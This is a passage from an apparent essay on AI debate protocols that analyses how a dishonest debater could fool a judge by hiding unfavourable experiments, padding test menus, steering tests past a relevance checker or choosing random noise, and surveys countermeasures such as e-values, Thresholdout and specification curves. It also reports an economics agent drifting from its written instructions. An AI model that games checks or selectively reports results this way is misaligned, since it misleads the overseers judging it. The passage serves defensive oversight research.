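A debater who runs 20 experiments has a 26% chance of getting at least two significant results, and can then show the judge a product of at least 256. If the product included every result, it would be that large at most one time in 256.

The dishonest debater in version B can do even better by arguing against an effect of the assumed size. It would score each non-significant result as 4.75 and each significant one as 0.0625, which also average 1 if the effect is real. Two non-significant results give a product of 22.6, so a debater who runs 20 experiments and hides the significant ones succeeds 93% of the time. To prevent this, the judge must know about each experiment before it starts and give any missing result the lowest score it could have had.

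### Testing hypotheses with AI agents under this rule

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that uses e-values in this way. One language-model agent designs a test of something that should be true if the hypothesis is. It sees the names of the tables and columns but none of the data. A second model rejects tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value with the formula

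e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

In their worked example, the agents investigate whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune protein. The scores fit κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 0.5/√p. The first test has a p-value of 1, so its e-value is 0.5. The second has a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of about 5.3, which brings the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test produces no p-value. The fourth has a p-value of 0.00047 and raises the product to 30.78, above the 10 needed for a 10% error rate. This total implies that the failed test also counted as 0.5, since the product would otherwise be about 61. Counting failures this way is a useful precaution because it stops an agent from gaining when an inconvenient test crashes.

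Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They shuffled columns of data to create cases with no real effect. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran at most three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene sets. The target false-positive rate was 10%.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
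|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| General coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

On the other gene set, POPPER had 8.5% false positives and 59.1% power. Its error rate stayed close to the target throughout, while Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that does not allow for stopping early, had much higher error rates.

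The relevance check matters because the mathematics assumes that every smaller null hypothesis is true whenever the main one is. A confounded comparison breaks this assumption. In version A, giving one copy extra training makes the test significant 80% of the time, so its supposed e-value averages nearly 13 instead of 1. The product of two such values reaches 256 in 64% of cases. The checker was also slightly lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

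The false-positive rate also depends on the agents' ability. With a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 set. The most common cause of failure in POPPER was misinterpreting a p-value. The agents made these mistakes without any incentive to favor a particular answer. Debaters rewarded for winning would have a reason to look for tests that get past the checker.

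### Repeated questions to one data set

It may be impossible to collect fresh data for every experiment if the dispute concerns historical records. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a way to reuse a holdout, which is a portion of the data reserved for checking results. The analyst can explore the rest of the data freely but consult the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout.

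For each question, Thresholdout compares the answer in the open data with the answer in the holdout. If the difference is below a threshold, it repeats the open-data answer, so the analyst learns only that the result held up. Otherwise, it gives the holdout answer with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. It also adds random noise to the threshold, so the analyst learns little about any individual record.

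An experiment in Dwork and colleagues' *Guilt Free Data Reuse* shows what can go wrong without this protection. They generated random records with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the label with more than 50% accuracy. They chose 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both the open data and the holdout, and used them to build a predictor. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on that same holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

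The program can confirm a very large number of results, as long as not too many of the results the analyst checks appear only in the open data. In the experiment, however, it could be wrong by up to four percentage points. The whole effect in version B is about that size, so the program could confirm a debater's false claim within its margin of error. A narrower margin would need a larger holdout.

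Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler limit based on how much the analyst has learned. If the holdout gives only yes-or-no answers, as in *The Generic Holdout* (2018), five answers have 2^5 = 32 possible histories, and the debater could choose a different final test for each. Dividing the 5% threshold by 32 corrects for all 32 tests. If the debater must stop at the first "yes", there are only six possible histories, and dividing by six is enough. In a debate, each side would need its own allowance of questions, or a dishonest debater could use up the shared one.

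### Logged searches and a final check

A judge could also let an agent search without limit, keep a full record, and test the winning analysis once on data that the search did not use. Shin (2026) tried this in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, where an agent had to find a good way to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit one script but not the scoring program, and a log recorded every attempt.

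Shin ran three separate searches on data up to 2016, with 661 attempts in all. Only after they had finished did he assemble the data for 2017 to 2025 and score each search's best method on it. The table compares the typical forecast error with that of a simple average of the forecasts:

| Search | Attempts | Error on the data searched | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
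| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three methods looked successful on the data that the agent had searched, but the third did worse than a simple average in the later holdout period. That period had only 36 quarters, and none of the improvements was statistically significant, so even the two apparent successes are uncertain. A debater who could run all three searches and show only the second would again be selecting results, this time based on the holdout data.

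The written instructions told the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged radical approaches if progress stalled. All three searches drifted away from the original method as improvements became harder to find, which was visible in the log but not in the scores. The agent could not edit the scoring program, but nothing enforced the written restrictions. If a debate's rules forbid certain analyses, a program should check for them wherever possible.

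### What a log misses

A log cannot show which results a debater predicted without running the tests, and seeing even part of the data helps a debater predict them. Suppose the debater in version A has already seen a quarter of the answers that each specification will use. It picks the specification that looks best so far and runs only that one. The log then contains a single entry, but the test is significant about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

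Shin also warns that the language model might have learned about the holdout period in training, even though the later data were not in the agent's files during the search. He therefore treats the holdout results as a safeguard rather than proof. POPPER's guarantee likewise assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data they test.

The final check therefore has to use fresh data. If that is impossible, the judge can correct for every test the debater could have chosen, as if it had run them all. Even a debater that could predict every result would then have no more than the 5% chance of a false positive that the Bonferroni correction allows.

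### When a debater chooses the noise

Many experiments involve chance at every step, so a dishonest debater can also select among random outcomes. Irving and colleagues describe this problem for debates about simulations. The judge can check only one step, so a debater could choose the noise to make each step plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. For example, if a quantity moves up or down by one with equal chances at each of 100 steps, a debater could claim that it went up every time. Each move had a 50% chance, but the whole path had a chance of less than one in 10^30.

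The opponent might show that the random movements failed to cancel out, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists. Fixing the random numbers in advance would work in theory, although they think debaters probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a solution in their work on doubly-efficient debate, so called because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Everyone receives the same computation before the debate starts, as a set of instructions to carry out. The first debater, Alice, goes through it step by step. At each random step:

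1. Alice states the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0.
2. Alice and her opponent, Bob, each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Each number comes from a separate copy of the debater that cannot see the other number.
3. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part. If it is no larger than Alice's probability, the result is 1.

If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, for instance, the total is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3. With a stated probability of 0.25, the result is 0. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the fractional part is too, so neither debater can control it alone. Alice could still state a false probability, but Bob can stop the debate at that step, and the judge then samples that step repeatedly to check her figure.

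The guarantee also requires the computation to be stable. If the probability that each judgement or observation it uses comes out as 1 changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ, where K is a fixed number. Without such a limit, Alice could shift the probability at each of 1,000 steps by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for the judge to notice, and together these shifts could reverse the answer.

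A significance test can be quite unstable in this sense. In the running example, suppose the real difference is right at the threshold for significance. If every answer from one copy becomes a tenth of a percentage point more likely to be wrong, and every answer from the other a tenth of a point less likely, the chance of a significant result changes by about 4.5 points, so K must be at least about 45. The protocol saves the judge work only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For 2,000 answers that is also about 45, so the judge would do better to run the whole test than to check one answer in a debate about it.

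*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires the debater who presents an argument to make it stable. In the paper's code example, that debater must supply enough tests that the conclusion holds even if the opponent doubts each one individually. If the argument is not stable, the protocol favors rejecting it.

Fixing the computation prevents a debater from choosing the noise, but someone still has to choose the computation. In one version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine example, the researcher writes the plan for the meta-analysis. In another, Alice writes and justifies the plan, and Bob can challenge any step. The guarantee for the second version holds only if every plan Alice could write for a false claim would fail more than two thirds of the time.

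On fresh data, each specification on the menu in version A meets this requirement because it succeeds only 5% of the time, but the confounded comparison, which succeeds 80% of the time, does not. Existing data are also a problem because their results are already settled. A specification that gives a significant result will give it every time, and there is a 64% chance that the menu contains one, so Alice could follow the protocol and still win with a selected test.

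### Plans that do not fit the claim

The main objection to a fixed plan is that it has to be written before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. A plan that counts false answers would be little use for a claim about how confidently the model states them. An unsuitable plan can also do more harm in training than in a single debate. If the same plan gives wrong verdicts on certain kinds of leaf claim, a dishonest debater can learn to steer arguments towards those claims instead of choosing which test to run.

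Exceptions to a plan restore some of the choice that it was meant to remove. If a debater can decide three yes-or-no questions after seeing the results, such as whether to exclude refusals, it has eight ways to run the test. In version A, eight independent tests would give at least one false positive 34% of the time. The actual rate would be lower because the eight analyses share most of their data, but it would still exceed the 5% rate of a single test.

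The drug-trial guideline suggests that the timing of changes to a plan matters more than their number. It allows many changes, but favours those made before anyone knows which patients had which treatment. A debate could likewise allow changes while the labels are hidden, and treat any later change as an extra test with a stricter threshold. This would deal with unreadable answers and similar surprises fairly easily, as long as the debaters cannot tell the copies apart.

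Exceptions cannot fix a plan that measures the wrong thing. Designers could write separate plans for common kinds of claim, such as a difference between two models or an average effect across many models. If no plan fits, the judge should leave the claim undecided instead of letting one debater improvise an analysis. The rules must then specify who loses when a claim is undecided, because a debater who benefits from an undecided claim will try to phrase the dispute so that no plan applies.

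## Tests chosen by the judge or by chance

Designers must write a fixed plan before they know what a debate will be about. They could instead wait until the debaters reach a leaf claim, then let someone other than the debaters choose the test.

### Four arrangements

The choice could work in four ways:

1. The judge designs the test.
2. Each debater proposes a test and the judge picks one.
3. The judge draws one test at random from the menu.
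4. A neutral program runs every test on the menu, and the judge decides from a summary of the results.

In version A, where the documents have no effect, the dishonest debater has a 5% chance of winning if the judge designs a sound test and the test uses fresh data. The debaters have no part in the design, so the test's soundness depends entirely on the judge's competence.

If the judge picks between two proposed tests, the dishonest debater can propose a biased one, perhaps by giving one copy of the model extra training. Suppose this test favours the dishonest debater 60% of the time, while the honest debater proposes a fair test that does so 5% of the time. If the judge cannot tell them apart and tosses a coin, the dishonest debater has a 32.5% chance of a favourable result. If the judge recognises the fair test four times out of five, that chance falls to 16%.

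A random draw from 20 fair tests produces a false positive 5% of the time, compared with 64% when the dishonest debater picks the best result. Even a debater that knows all 20 results gains nothing, because it cannot influence the draw. The judge has to fix the list of tests before the draw, and neither debater must be able to control the random number. The method from doubly-efficient debate, in which each side supplies a random number, would work for this.

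A single fair test still misses the effect 20% of the time in version B, where the documents do help. If the judge draws three tests and requires at least two significant results, the dishonest debater's chance of winning falls to about 10% in version B and to less than 1% in version A.

If the tests are independent, the most accurate method is to run all 20 and accept the claim when at least eight are significant. But this takes 20 experiments, and tests that share data need a different summary than a count of significant results.

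### Summarising tests that share data

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; revised version published in a journal in 2020) introduces a way to summarise many related analyses. The researcher first lists every decision the analysis requires and the reasonable options for each. Combining the options gives a set of specifications, and the researcher removes any that do not fit the theory, are statistically invalid or repeat another. The researcher then runs the rest and plots the estimates from smallest to largest in a specification curve, marking the choices behind each one.

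The last step is a joint test of whether the whole set of results could easily have arisen if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate it with a disputed study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified five main decisions, such as which extreme storms to exclude and how to measure the femininity of a name. Together these gave 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more.

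Of these estimates, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. To find out what chance would produce, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the 500 data sets, which gives a joint p-value of 0.85. The agreement in direction was also weak evidence. All the specifications used much the same storms, so shuffled data produced agreement at least as strong about 16% of the time.

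A second example, from a field experiment, held up much better. Employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names, and this result was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, with a joint p-value below 0.002. The experiment also suggested that these applicants gained less from a better CV. For this result, the joint p-value was 0.03 using the median estimate but 0.16 using the number of significant results. A debater could choose whichever summary statistic suited it, so the judge has to fix that in advance too.

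A curve can also let the judge avoid ruling on some disagreements. Four published critiques of the hurricane study proposed different analyses, and the original team disputed some of them. Simonsohn and colleagues found that even with the original team's set of storms and treatment of damage costs, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant. A judge could therefore reject the finding as fragile without deciding whether the critics were right about the storms or the costs.

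### How a debater can pad the menu

A random draw and a joint test both depend on what is on the menu. If the dishonest debater can add tests, it can fill the menu with ones that favour its side. In version A, suppose 10 of the 20 tests are fair and the other 10 favour the dishonest debater 60% of the time. A random draw then favours it

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325

or 32.5% of the time. Even if the biased tests always gave a significant result when the claim was true, a significant result would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.8, instead of 16. Drawing three tests and requiring two significant results helps only a little, because the dishonest debater still wins about 24% of the time.

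In version B, the dishonest debater would add weak tests instead. The table shows how often it wins if half the tests on the menu have 10% power and all the tests are independent. The joint test here supports the claim if at least four of the 20 tests are significant, which happens less than 2% of the time by chance.

| How the judge reaches a verdict | Version A, fair menu | Version A, half biased | Version B, fair menu | Version B, half weak |
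|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dishonest debater picks the test after seeing the results | 64% | Over 99% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Random draw of one test | 5% | 32.5% | 20% | 55% |
| All tests, with at least eight significant | Under 0.1% | 28% | Under 0.1% | 17% |
| All tests, with the joint test | 2% | 96% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The joint test works very well with weak tests, and Simonsohn and colleagues point out that it stays accurate even if some specifications produce too many false positives because they violate a statistical assumption. It is unreliable when tests are biased by confounding, because shuffling cannot separate the effect of the documents from that of a confounder.

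Weak tests can still mislead a judge who asks how large the effect is. In version B, the median fall in the error rate across the fair tests is about 4.3 percentage points. If the other half of the menu uses only 15% of the documents, the median fall shrinks to about 2.5 points. The guide *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* says there is no value in showing that hundreds of specifications fail to find an effect if nobody would reasonably propose them. It also requires every specification in the set to test the same question.

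A debater can also pad the list of tests with near-copies. For example, Simonsohn and colleagues treat adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm as redundant with adding 1.1. Suppose the 10 biased tests are trivial variations on a single test. If the judge groups them together and draws a group before drawing a test, only one of the 11 groups is biased, and the dishonest debater's chance falls from 32.5% to 10%.

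Padding the menu is even easier when a debater knows the results in advance. In version A, a debater that had privately tried 200 reasonable specifications on existing data would have found about 10 significant results by luck. If it put those on the menu with 10 untested ones, a randomly drawn test would favour it 52.5% of the time, although every test would look fair. Running the drawn test on fresh data lowers this to 5%. The judge therefore needs either fresh data or a menu that the debaters wrote before they could see any data.

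### When the judge knows too little to choose

The main objection to letting the judge choose is that it assigns the choice to the participant who knows least. The argument has four steps:

1. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge knows less than the debaters.
2. Choosing a good test takes knowledge of the subject, since the judge has to notice confounding, low power and measures that miss the point.
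3. A judge who chooses alone will therefore sometimes choose badly.
4. A judge who asks for advice has to ask the debaters, and at least one of them wants a misleading test.

If all four hold, the judge's choice will either be poor or reflect the advice of the more persuasive debater.

The first step is true by design, but the second is only partly true. A judge needs more knowledge to design an experiment than to confirm a flaw that the honest debater has pointed out, although experiments on debate show that judges do not always check objections.

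The third step is right, but how much harm the judge does depends on the kind of mistake. If the judge designs an otherwise sound test with only 50% power, the false-positive rate in version A is still 5%, but the dishonest debater's chance of success in version B rises from 20% to 50%. So a judge who knows little about statistics should at least have a rule for the minimum sample size.

The fourth step does not use the fact that the two debaters want opposite things. One way to use it is to let them take turns vetoing tests on the menu until one remains. Each vetoes the tests that are worst for its side, so the remaining test comes from the middle of the range. If six of the 20 tests in version A are biased, a random draw favours the dishonest debater 21.5% of the time, whereas vetoing leaves a fair test, which favours that debater 5% of the time. But if most of the menu is biased, vetoing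 leaves a biased test and does worse than a random draw. The method also requires the honest debater to recognise which tests are biased.

The judge could instead ask the debaters to agree on a test before anyone knows its result. But debate is zero-sum, so a test that improves one debater's chances worsens the other's. If the fallback is a random draw from the half-biased menu, the dishonest debater in version A can expect to win 32.5% of the time, so it has no reason to accept a fair test that gives it a 5% chance. Two debaters who estimate their chances in the same way will only agree on a test that is about as good for each as the fallback, so the choice of fallback matters more than the opportunity to agree.

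Random draws avoid most of the objection, since drawing a number takes no expertise, but writing the list of analyses to draw from still does. Simonsohn and colleagues say that "only an expert, not an algorithm" can identify the reasonable specifications, and that different experts will produce different sets. They wrote this before AI agents could plan analyses. The debaters may now be expert enough to write the list, but it is still a problem that each of them is arguing for one side.

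### Rival scientists who agreed on their tests

Scientists with opposing theories have more reason to agree on a test than debaters do, since they also want to learn the answer. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a study together with neutral researchers. One of the largest such collaborations, run by the Cogitate Consortium, tests two theories of consciousness. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and its authors include leading supporters of both theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

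Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate that network mainly towards the back of the brain's cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays an especially important role. The two sides agreed on three predictions, criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret the outcomes.

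Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy.

| What the study tested | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | Predicted the back of the cortex, and the data agreed | Predicted the prefrontal cortex, which held the image's category but little or nothing about its orientation |
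| How activity changes while the image is visible | Predicted sustained activity at the back, which 25 of 657 electrodes there recorded | Predicted bursts when the image appears and disappears, but no prefrontal electrode of 655 showed both as predicted |
| Which areas become synchronised | Predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, which did not appear | Predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, which appeared only on a measure outside the plan |

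The missing second burst was hard to blame on the equipment, because electrodes in visual areas recorded responses when the image disappeared, and the prefrontal cortex had responded strongly when the same image appeared. The workspace theory's supporters also could not easily call the test unfair, because they had accepted it.

The planned measure of synchrony, in the last row of the table, supported neither theory. Ferrante and colleagues then tried a second one, partly because the planned measure is sensitive to noise, and the second measure's results fitted the workspace theory. Without a dated plan, a supporter of that theory could have reported only the second measure.

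Ferrante and colleagues still did not name a winner. They invited readers to weigh the evidence and let each side add its own interpretation to the article. Supporters of integrated information theory took the results as confirming that areas at the back of the cortex are sufficient for consciousness, but accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of the workspace theory published a separate interpretation of the same data, and argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements rather than the theories. The New York Times (2025) reported that the project had run into the conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid.

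The agreement had left room for this dispute. The study tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not the theory's central mathematical or computational idea, so supporters could give up a location and keep the theory. The two sides had ranked the predictions by importance but had no formula for combining results from different predictions and recording methods. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs one. The criteria were also lenient, because success on one feature of an image could be enough to pass.

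A debate judge has to name a winner, so the debaters would have to agree on more than the scientists did. They would need a rule for combining the results and would have to accept before the test that the leaf claim decides the main question. The collaboration was also slow. Its organisers began planning in 2018, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the theories again in mice and non-human primates.

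### Checking a claim about data with few samples

A judge who has settled on a test may still be unable to collect enough data to run it. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) study when a verifier with little data of its own can check the conclusions of a prover it does not trust. Both can draw samples from the same population, but the prover has many more. The method must reject bad conclusions with high probability, even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power.

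The judge can check some claims by random sampling. If a debater says that a copy of the model gives false answers 17% of the time, the judge can put about 600 random questions to it and estimate the rate to within three percentage points. This estimate does not depend on how the debater reached its figure or how many analyses it tried. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with methods that only prove that a computation ran correctly, which would not detect skewed input data.

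It is harder to check that no better explanation exists. Suppose a debater offers a rule for predicting which answers are false and says it is nearly the best rule of its kind. The judge can measure the rule's error rate, but whether an error rate of 15% is good or bad depends on the error rates of the other rules.

The prover can sometimes help by pointing to data on which every rule of that kind must make errors. Suppose each rule predicts a false answer whenever a question's difficulty is above some cutoff. The prover shows that 10% of all cases are easy questions with false answers, and another 10% are harder questions with correct answers. Any cutoff low enough to catch even one of those false answers would also flag all the correct answers to the harder questions, so every cutoff is wrong at least 10% of the time. The judge only has to check the two percentages with a modest sample,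 instead of trying every cutoff.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cutoffs. The number of samples needed to find a good rule grows roughly in proportion to d, but the number needed to check one grows roughly with the square root of d. With 10,000 cutoffs instead of one, the judge would need about 100 times as many samples and the debater about 10,000 times as many. For another family of rules, however, they prove that checking takes nearly as many samples as learning. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja, 2022) later showed that the number of samples needed for checking can never grow more slowly than the square root of d, where d here measures how flexible the family of rules is.

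The judge can also give a debater the laborious work and hide checks in it. In the running example, the judge could score 60 answers itself, mix them with 940 others, and ask a debater to score all 1,000. A debater that falsified a random 5% of the scores would pass all 60 checks less than 5% of the time. The judge picks the questions, so the debater cannot select favourable ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such methods might allow some scientific findings to be verified with fewer resources. One example is a study linking accordion playing to cancer. Accordion players may simply be older, so the researchers would have to show that their explanation predicts cancer better than alternatives that give more weight to age. The methods might also help check a negative result, such as the claim that no genetic variant on a chromosome is associated with a disease.

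To use these checks in debate, the judge must be able to sample from the population that the claim is about, which rules out many historical records. The prover also only has to beat the alternatives in the stated family, so the checks would miss a confounder that nobody measured.

Two opposed provers can reduce the judge's work much further. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a judge who must decide which of two models is more accurate, when checking even one case might require an expensive laboratory experiment. In their simplest method, the judge draws cases at random and both provers report what they claim is the correct answer for each. If the reports differ, the judge runs the experiment for one disputed case and then accepts all the reports from whichever prover was right about it. A single experiment is enough, provided that one prover is honest throughout.

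Canetti and colleagues show that, for very precise comparisons, a judge with only one prover would have to learn the truth about almost every possible case. With two provers, the judge can avoid this only by choosing which case to investigate and knowing something about how common different cases are. A judge who lacks either of these and wants an error of at most one percentage point needs at least 100 samples with known answers.

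In the running example, the judge could have both debaters score the same 1,000 answers from each copy and settle one disagreement itself. If the scoring involved judgement, an honest debater could lose the whole comparison by making one mistake. Even if both debaters scored every answer correctly, the judge could still accept a false claim if it drew questions only from the topics that the documents cover.
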